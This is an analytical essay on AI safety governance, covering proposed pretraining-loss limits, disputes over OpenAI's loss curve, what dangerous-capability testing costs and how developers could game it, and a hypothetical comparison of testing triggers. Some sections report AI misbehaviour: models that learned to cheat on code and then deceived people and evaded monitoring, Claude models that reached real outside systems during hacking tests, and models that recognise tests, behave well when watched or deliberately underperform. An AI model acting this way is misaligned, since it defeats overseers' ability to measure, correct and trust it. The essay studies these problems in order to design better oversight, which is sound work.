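A small drop in pretraining loss greatly raises the probability a model gives to a long passage. A model with a loss of L typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−L), so lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 raises this typical probability from 37 to 47 percent. Because these gains multiply across tokens, the model with the lower loss gives a 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher (e^(0.23 × 100)).

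### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes a pretrained model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it compactly by giving short codes to likely tokens. At a loss of 0.99, the ideal code takes 1.43 bits per token, and at 0.76 it takes 1.10. Pachocki argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, and that the pace of AI progress therefore depends above all on how fast the compressors improve.

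The proposal has two steps, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). Companies would first publish more about their losses and work out how to compare them. They would then agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not develop models beyond a limit until they had reached a particular safety milestone, such as a new generation of tools for monitoring models' written reasoning. According to Kaplan, each company could adopt the limits individually.

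Pachocki sees this as urgent because AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining. This could bring a rapid series of advances as early as 2027, and methods for monitoring models probably won't improve as fast.

OpenAI began the first step by publishing the losses of its own models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its internal code. OpenAI's staff like this test because the code is private, so a model can't have memorised it from the web. The table combines the figures from 杨 and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the typical probabilities they imply.

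| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in hacking and advanced maths |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open maths problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

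The last row is a prediction, and it is also the best argument for a limit. A dangerous-capability test can't detect an ability that nobody thought to test for, but loss would still show that a model had entered unfamiliar territory. However, not knowing which abilities will appear also makes it hard to choose the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss axis. A limit at 0.70 would be a decision to stop and investigate, since there is no evidence that 0.70 is dangerous and 0.72 is safe.

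Pachocki concedes that pretraining loss has several weaknesses as a shared limit. Companies measure it on different data, it doesn't correspond directly to real tasks, and letting a model reason at length makes the model more capable without lowering its loss. Nobody knows how low loss can go. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because some of what programmers write is arbitrary. Pachocki expects small improvements to matter more as models approach that minimum.

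The compute needed to get from one loss limit to the next depends heavily on the floor, which is E in the power law L = E + A/C^α from the section on forecasts. Suppose α is 0.1. If the floor is 0.30, going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 takes (0.46/0.40)^10, or about 4 times the compute. If the floor is 0.60, it takes (0.16/0.10)^10, or about 110 times. Limits set at equal steps in loss could therefore be very unevenly spaced in compute, and perhaps in ability.

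### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration described earlier, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, plotted by release date, with the break in February 2026, and excluded an unreleased internal model.

A bend in this direction is surprising. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the power law implies that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall should get smaller as models improve. A sevenfold increase means OpenAI began to use much more compute, found much better methods or data, or measured something other than general progress.

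The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the later trend line covers only about nine months of releases and the earlier one fits its points badly. Loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly moved for years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was barely better at pretraining. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

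gw thinks METR should have included an ordinary explanation for the flat years. OpenAI is widely believed to have struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements that people had made in the normal way, and then caught up on computing power with a few successively larger runs. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for such runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other hypothesis has to explain the evidence better than this one.

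If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than either of METR's lines. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the 0.76 model in about September 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. The three rates give very different dates for the next window:

| Yearly fall in loss | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 0.022 (METR, before February 2026) | 33 months |
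| 0.043 (average since GPT-4) | 17 months |
| 0.156 (METR, after February 2026) | 5 months |

Anthropic's curve offers a partial check, since OpenAI's pretraining troubles shouldn't have affected it. METR has since added that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that part of the contrast may come from how flat OpenAI's curve was before. Catching up probably explains much of the bend in OpenAI's curve, but perhaps not all of it. The next few models should help show how much, because a company that is only catching up will slow down again once it has caught up.

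The measurement could also be at fault. In Mowshowitz's account, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. His doubt is reasonable, because every model is tested on the same text and much of the sampling error cancels out in a comparison. A change in the training data is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the things that pretraining teams work on. A model that trains on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, will have a lower loss on this test even if it improves at nothing else.

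### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, like Pachocki, wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool. Four days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz had publicly asked Anthropic for its loss figures and complained that the company preferred capability tests but didn't name a concrete measure. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the reply included a loss curve from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models.

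Readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Loss is measured per token, and models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 1,000 for each. If one model splits the file into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,000, their losses are 0.80 and 1.00.

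The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If the new method used 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 in GPT-4's units, and some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 would disappear. The steep fall in 2026 would remain, unless OpenAI changed the method again.

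Kaplan's first objection to a loss limit is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 illustrated. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, reproduces the fuller evidence, which pairs loss with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
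| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. The table also allows a rough estimate of the reduction in loss that a year or so of reinforcement learning was worth. GPT-4.5 had 0.028 less loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have required loss to fall by a little over 0.06, about the distance from 0.76 to the window where Pachocki expects unknown abilities to appear. This estimate rests on only one pair of models, but the effect is clearly not negligible.

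These figures are weaker evidence against Pachocki's underlying theory than against a simple loss limit. In that theory, reinforcement learning draws out abilities that pretraining has made possible, so a model with a given loss would have a ceiling that no later training could raise. o3 could have been much closer to that ceiling than GPT-4o was. A loss limit would then still restrict what companies could eventually get out of a model, but the ceiling might be far above what the model could do when first tested. Nobody has shown that such a ceiling exists or where it would be.

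The second objection is that developers can influence the measured loss. oaoage reports that it depends on how a company structures its training and on the evaluation format. A limit would tempt developers to keep loss high, whereas researchers are usually tempted to make it look low. A company could leave text resembling the test out of pretraining, keep its loss above the limit, and then teach the model the same material in a later stage that the limit doesn't cover.

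Third, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more dangerous training, because they would have every reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, cites research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Lorica adds, drawing on Anthropic's post, that companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a company that waits a year at a limit could then start a run equivalent to one with ten times the compute of the run it gave up.

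Waiting would create that risk under almost any limit on training. Pachocki's plan partly addresses it by setting a series of limits, so that a company allowed past one would soon reach the next. The push towards reinforcement learning is a problem more specific to a limit on pretraining loss. It would be strongest if loss were the only measure, which Pachocki didn't propose.

Kaplan instead proposes combining measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer than loss to what people fear, and the first would have caught o3, but they are harder to determine. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration remained very uncertain even though METR had access to internal data, and a test of whether a model can evade monitoring may fail if the model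 recognises the test.

*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) proposes dropping loss from the limits altogether, because two models of equal capacity can have very different losses if they divide text differently, and because loss can't be used to predict what an agent will do with access to other software. O'Shei wants developers to test task completion, respect for access restrictions and safe behaviour in isolated environments. Such tests are necessary, but they come later and share the weaknesses of other dangerous-capability tests, including that they miss abilities nobody has thought of. The objection about dividing text is fairly easy to answer.

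### Why the indices did not bend

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in February 2026, though the large apparent speedup in pretraining that month might have been expected to produce one. On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible reason in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

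A model's benchmark results may depend on both the quality of its base model and how well it uses the tokens it writes before answering. Better use of those tokens can raise scores while loss stays nearly the same. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time. Both indices let models write as many tokens as are useful, so the indices reflect both kinds of progress together. They could therefore have kept rising steadily while the main source of improvement changed from better reasoning to better pretraining.

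The history of the two measures fits this fairly well. The forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models began to climb Epoch AI's index about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat while its models' progress on the index accelerated. A trigger based on loss would therefore have missed the 2024 change, and one based on how fast an index rises would have missed the 2026 change.

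This explanation is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same benchmarks and making them answer immediately, without written reasoning. If better base models were driving progress in 2026, these scores should have started rising faster at about the same time as the loss curve bent. If they didn't, a change in the training data would become a more likely explanation of OpenAI's curve. There could also be a delay, because companies need time to learn how to post-train a new kind of base model, so the indices may still bend later.

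### What a workable limit would need

Companies would first need a common text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's private code can't be used for this, because OpenAI's models, unlike its competitors', may have learned the company's habits from similar material. An independent body could commission new text and keep it secret. It would need samples from several fields, since a model can become much better at chemistry without predicting code any better. It would also have to replace the samples from time to time and run some older models on both the old and new samples, so that the limits stayed comparable.

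Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the units problem. If the file in the earlier example has 4,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.25 per character, however they split the text.

The independent body would also have to do the measuring, or at least supervise it. Its staff could run the text on the developer's machines, so that the model's weights stay there, and delete the text afterwards. They would need a rule about which version of a model to measure. In the experiments by Yano and colleagues described earlier, lowering the learning rate cut an 8-billion-parameter model's loss by as much as 0.127. Losses on different text aren't directly comparable, but a drop of that order at the end of a run would be about twice the distance from 0.76 to 0.70. A snapshot could therefore look safely above the limit until the last tenth of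 the run. Measuring a copy that the developer has quickly finished training, as described in the section on snapshots, would give earlier warning.

A second limit would have to cover post-training, and the developer would stop at whichever limit it reached first. With a loss limit of 0.89 and an index limit of 145, OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4.5 because of its loss and at o3 because of its index score, while GPT-4o and o1 would have passed. The second limit weakens the incentive to replace pretraining with reinforcement learning, because gains from either would count. But it also brings back the problems of an index, including saturated benchmarks and developers who tune their models to the tests.

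Finally, the companies would have to define the milestones and start work on them early enough. If loss falls by v a year and the work takes m years, it has to start when a model's loss reaches

alert threshold = limit + v × m.

If the limit is 0.70 and the work takes six months, the alert would be at about 0.78 using METR's later rate, or about 0.72 using the average rate since GPT-4. OpenAI's models have already passed 0.78. Which rate applies depends on whether OpenAI was mainly catching up in 2026. A company that waited to find out could, by its own figures, lose the time it needed for the work.

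## Cost, gaming and a side-by-side comparison

A developer that wants an earlier warning has to test more often or act on less direct evidence. Extra tests take money and time, and both options give the developer, and possibly the model, new ways to distort the result. The pre-release test has many of the same weaknesses, though some affect it less.

### What a round of tests costs

Leading developers have published hardly any figures for the computation or staff time that a full round of dangerous-capability tests takes. For automated tests, the computation is easy to estimate. Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. Suppose a developer runs each of 228 tasks six times, using a million tokens per attempt. That comes to about 1.4 billion tokens. If the model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, as the larger Olmo 3 did in its main pretraining, the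 round takes less than 0.01 percent as much computation as the training. At 100 million tokens per attempt, it still takes less than 1 percent. Chips work less efficiently when a model generates text than when it trains, so the tests' share of chip time may be several times higher.

Preparing a snapshot can take more computation than testing it. Each of Olmo 3's mid-training runs used just under 2 percent as many tokens as the pretraining before it, so running mid-training on copies of five snapshots would add almost 10 percent to the number of tokens used in pretraining.

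Skilled people are probably a larger expense, because somebody has to write the tasks and measure how long humans take to do them. METR paid the developers in its productivity trials $150 an hour at first and $50 later. At those rates, one person's attempt at a 16-hour task costs $800 to $2,400. But METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that agents can complete tasks that would take humans weeks on MirrorCode, a benchmark on which they rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code. One human attempt at a three-week task costs $6,000 to $18,000. Three human attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost roughly $400,000 to $1.1 million, not counting the cost of testing models.

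The developer pays this cost once and can then reuse the tasks on any number of snapshots until models saturate them, so frequent testing lowers the cost per test. It also causes less delay, because staff can test a snapshot while training continues, whereas a pre-release test holds up the product until the test is finished.

### Automation and its hazards

Software can run the tests and do most of the reading afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model might have reached the internet. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work.

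The search was carried out because testing can itself be hazardous. In four hacking tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards of the released versions. One of the incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

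More tests mean more chances for this kind of mistake. If each round has a 1 percent chance of a serious containment failure, 20 rounds have an 18 percent chance of at least one. Each pre-release test carries the same risk, but the developer runs fewer of them. The cost of interval testing therefore includes containment, which the developer has to pay for before the first snapshot is ready.

Automated review also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a group of tests that had internet access. Staff found them only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so designing new tests still seems to need people too.

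### Trials that a developer can't repeat often

Trials with human participants give some of the best evidence about danger, but they are the hardest to repeat. Suppose novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task 20 percent of the time without a model, and a developer wants to know whether a model raises this to 40 percent. The developer would need about 80 people with the model and 80 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each snapshot of the model would need new participants, because people who have done the task are no longer novices, so testing four snapshots would take about 640 people. The trials would also take so long that the earlier snapshots would be of little interest by the time the last group finished.

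Expert testers can work faster, but their time is limited too. If a demanding round of tests takes two weeks and the developer wants one every four weeks, its evaluators will spend half their time running tests and have less time to improve them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for lengthening its testing interval in 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a less expensive arrangement, in which developers run part of a benchmark first and the rest only if the result is close to an area of concern. Developers can apply the same principle to the whole programme by running automated tests on many snapshots, bringing in experts when the results look worrying, and holding a human trial perhaps once per generation of models. A developer that tests only before release faces the same limit on human trials, so it saves money mainly by skipping the automated tests, which are the least expensive part.

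### How a developer could avoid a trigger

There is little public evidence that any company has deliberately arranged its training to avoid a safety test. But opportunities to do so are easy to find, and a company racing its competitors has a motive.

A rule based on effective compute lets the developer influence when a test is due, because the developer estimates its own efficiency gains. Suppose the rule requires a test whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last tested model. A new model uses three times as much physical computation, and better methods make each operation three times as effective. Effective compute has then grown ninefold, so a test is due. But if the developer estimates the efficiency gain at 1.3 times, the calculated growth is only 3.9-fold and no test is required. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary so widely that outsiders would struggle to prove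 the developer wrong.

This is even easier if a badly worded rule lets the developer compare each model only with its immediate predecessor, because three successive 3.9-fold increases produce 59-fold growth without a test. Google avoids this problem by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed.

A pre-release test is harder to avoid in this way because the release date is public. But the developer can still use a model in-house for months before the test is required, or release a less capable version and improve it afterwards.

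Progress can also move to a stage that the trigger doesn't cover. Kaplan raised this objection to a limit on pretraining loss, but it applies equally to a count of training computation, which leaves out gains from better tools and longer reasoning. The pre-release test covers more because it measures the combined effect of everything the developer has done so far. It misses only later upgrades and whatever outsiders build around the model.

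Triggers based on a trend leave a company the most room for choice. Suppose the true slope ratio is exactly 2, and a company can defend five different analyses of it. If each analysis is equally likely to come out above or below 2, independently of the others, the chance that at least one comes out below 2 is 31 in 32. Real analyses share most of their data, so the chance is lower. But according to Brinsa, METR thought that most of its alternative estimates for Anthropic, which ran from 1.1 to 2.9, fitted the data about equally well. Even an honest company might prefer the estimate that suits it. A company also chooses the tests and the pass mark for a release decision, but a score on one test leaves it fewer choices than a ratio of two slopes.

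Training on test questions makes a model look more capable. On a dangerous-capability test, this can only cause a false alarm, but with a slope ratio it can hide an acceleration. Suppose an index rises 15 points in the 18 months before the breakpoint and 20 points in the year after it, giving a slope ratio of 2. If the model at the breakpoint had trained on some of the questions and scored 3 points too high, the measured rises would be 18 and 17 points, and the ratio would fall to 1.4.

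A developer could lower a dangerous-capability score by teaching the model to refuse questions like those in the test, or to answer them badly. Refusals are useful in a product, so a developer may train the model to refuse without intending to cheat. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score comes from refusal or deliberate underperformance. Someone who steals the weights can often remove the refusals by further training, so testers need to measure the model's underlying ability.

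Interval testing is more prone to this problem because it gives the developer more feedback. After an alarming score, staff can change the training data, test the next snapshot, and repeat until the score looks better. They may have removed the dangerous ability, or only the model's tendency to show it on that test. A single official test before release gives them one chance to react, although a company can still run the same test privately beforehand.

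### Models that recognise tests

The model itself may also distort the results. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests, which look for bad behaviour, from capability tests. It had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and the agents often identified environments that looked fake or tasks that looked like traps.

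A model with this skill could behave well on tests of its behaviour and do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. There is more evidence for the first effect. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0 percent of cases. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

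Deliberate underperformance would do more damage to a capability trigger. On the curve in the forecasting example, the odds of success quadruple with every tenfold increase in effective compute. A model that could score 60 percent but deliberately scored 30 percent would therefore appear to have an eighth of its actual effective compute, a gap too large for a sixfold buffer to cover.

Gaming probably affects the pre-release test at least as much as tests on snapshots. The finished model is usually the most capable one, and some kinds of training seem to make models more aware that they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments with OpenAI's o3 in which alignment training at least doubled this awareness. A snapshot from before that training may give a more accurate result, and testing a series of snapshots can show a suspicious drop in scores that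 a single test would miss.

Pretraining loss is harder for a model to distort, because the model would have to get worse at predicting ordinary text, and pretraining constantly corrects that. Forecasts based on test scores lack this protection. If every model in the series scored as if it had an eighth of its actual effective compute, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the forecast date for crossing the threshold would be about 11 months too late.

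Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes down that it suspects it is being tested. *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions that Anthropic's Mythos model behaved as if it knew about a test, with no sign of this in its reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden abilities.

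### Remedies

A developer can give up much of its freedom to choose by publishing the rule before the training run starts. The rule should fix the benchmarks, the baseline, the method for estimating efficiency, the number of tests and what happens after a bad result. An outside body could keep some of the tasks secret and run them itself. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people within a company who assess a model from those who develop it.

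Unannounced tests would make it harder for a developer to plan around a date. Suppose an outside body has a one-in-eight chance of testing a snapshot each week. On average, this costs as much as a test every eight weeks, but the developer never knows which version will be tested. Because the gaps vary, there is a 20 percent chance that 12 weeks will pass without a test, so the developer would still need a maximum interval.

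The obvious remedy for distortion by models is to make tests more like real use and to monitor real use as well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployments, and audits in which people look for failures. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on related tasks, recommended for other reasons in the section on snapshots, should also make it harder for the model to hide an ability. None of these methods can prove that a model is hiding nothing, but a model that is hiding something would have to defeat several of them in a consistent way.

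Outside assessors can check some of this, if the company lets them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want audit findings to expire when the system changes, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They combine regular deep assessments with reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks, so a company would gain less by timing a model around any one test.

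METR has tried assessing companies instead of single releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. A company can't avoid this kind of assessment by delaying a release, but it can still prepare for dates it knows in advance.

### What private evidence changes

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic has since announced for outside evaluators. They could therefore judge the argument as Anthropic presented it, but could not compare it with the company's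 records.

Outsiders can learn things from an internal report that are missing from the public version. The public version said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public version is 186 pages long, according to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, so even a long report may not give readers the evidence that matters.

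The difference matters for a trigger set at a doubling. Someone who read only the public version could have thought Anthropic was still some way from a doubling, while readers of the private version would have known that it might already have reached one.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. But if a company blocked a review, the public might never learn that the review existed.

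Access improved during the review. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave them work computers and office space, and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

A right to publish doesn't make all the evidence public. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed. METR could at least disclose which kinds of evidence were missing and whether they mattered to its conclusions. Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the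 details could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the measurements most open to interpretation.

### One case under different triggers

A hypothetical case shows the differences in timing more clearly. A developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year. One of its models crosses the capability threshold at month 12, the pre-release test takes place at month 15, and the safeguards take five months to build. Test results are immediate and correct, and nobody games the tests.

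With only the pre-release test, work on the safeguards starts at month 15 and finishes at month 20. The developer can protect customers by delaying the release until then, but it will have kept a dangerous model in-house for eight months without the safeguards.

Now suppose the developer tests at every fourfold growth in effective compute and has a sixfold buffer. At tenfold growth a year, fourfold growth takes 7.2 months, so the tests fall at months 0, 7.2 and 14.4. Sixfold growth takes 9.3 months, so the model reaches the alert threshold at about month 2.7. The developer discovers this in the test at month 7.2 and has the safeguards ready at month 12.2, about a week after the crossing.

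A third developer acts on a forecast centred on month 12, with a standard deviation of 3 months. It starts work when the chance of a crossing within the next five months reaches 20 percent. In a normal distribution, the 20 percent point is 0.84 standard deviations below the average, or about month 9.5. Work therefore starts five months earlier, at month 4.5, and the safeguards are ready at month 9.5. If the forecast is centred four months too late, on month 16, work starts four months later and the safeguards are ready at month 13.5.

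A trigger that waits for the rate of progress to double never fires, because the rate never changes.

| Trigger | Work starts | Safeguards ready | Compared with the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test | Month 15 | Month 20 | 8 months late |
| Tests at every fourfold growth, sixfold buffer | Month 7.2 | Month 12.2 | About a week late |
| Forecast centred on month 12 | Month 4.5 | Month 9.5 | 2.5 months early |
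| Forecast centred on month 16 | Month 8.5 | Month 13.5 | 1.5 months late |
| Doubled rate of progress | Never | Never | No safeguards |

### Which assumptions decide the result

The pre-release test does so much worse because we assume that the model crosses the threshold three months before the test and that the danger starts at the crossing. If the safeguard were a filter against misuse by customers, the developer could finish it at month 20, release the model then and lose only time and revenue. The eight months matter when the safeguard protects against theft, because a model can be stolen before it is released.

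Interval testing's near miss was partly luck. About 60 percent of possible start dates for the schedule would have led to a test early enough for the safeguards to be ready by month 12. With the worst start date, they would be ready at month 14.9. According to the buffer formula, a 10.4-fold buffer would guarantee success.

The real size of the buffer matters even more. If the alert threshold is actually less than 2.5-fold below the capability threshold, the test at month 7.2 doesn't trigger the alert. The next test is at month 14.4, so the safeguards are ready at month 19.4, hardly earlier than with a pre-release test. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic could not establish the buffer in one of its domains in its first year.

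The forecast works as long as it is no more than about 2.5 months late. A developer that acted at a 10 percent chance instead of 20 percent would have the safeguards ready at month 8.2 and could tolerate an error of 3.8 months, but would have more false alarms. A larger standard deviation also makes the developer start earlier, so admitting uncertainty is safer than giving a confident forecast that turns out wrong. An error of four months would not be extreme, given how far most recent forecasts underestimated progress.

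The next table shows when the safeguards would be ready if the lead time were different, or if the rate of progress doubled at month 6. If the rate doubles, the crossing comes at month 9. The pre-release test stays at month 15, nobody revises the forecasts, and the rate trigger needs three months of data to fire.

| Trigger | Two-month safeguard | Twelve-month safeguard | Progress doubles at month 6 |
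|---|---|---|---|
| Time of crossing | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 9 |
| Pre-release test | Month 17 | Month 27 | Month 20 |
| Tests at every fourfold growth | Month 9.2 | Month 19.2 | Month 11.6 |
| Forecast centred on month 12 | Month 9.5 | Month 12 | Month 9.5 |
| Forecast centred on month 16 | Month 13.5 | Month 13.5 | Month 13.5 |
| Doubled rate of progress | Never | Never | Month 14 |

For a two-month safeguard, interval testing is slightly faster than the accurate forecast and much faster than the late one. For a twelve-month safeguard, only the accurate forecast is in time, and barely, because the developer has to start at month 0. The lead time hardly affects the forecast triggers, because with a longer lead time the developer looks further ahead and starts earlier. When the pace of progress doubles, every trigger is late, and the rate trigger fires only at the crossing. The accurate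 forecast does best because work began before the pace changed.

Distorted test results change the ranking again. If the model looks eight times weaker in effective compute, as in the example of underperformance, it doesn't appear to reach the alert threshold until month 13.5. The interval tests detect this at month 14.4, and the safeguards are ready at month 19.4. A pre-release test that checks only for the capability threshold would clear the model.

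The case includes no false alarm, which favours the early triggers. If progress had stalled at month 5, the forecast would have led the developer to build a safeguard it did not yet need, and so would the interval test at month 7.2 if the model had already passed the alert threshold. The pre-release test would have caused no extra work or delay. A false alarm matters more if the safeguard is slowing research for five months, because the developer can't recover the lost time. Five months of work on better monitoring will probably be useful for a later model.
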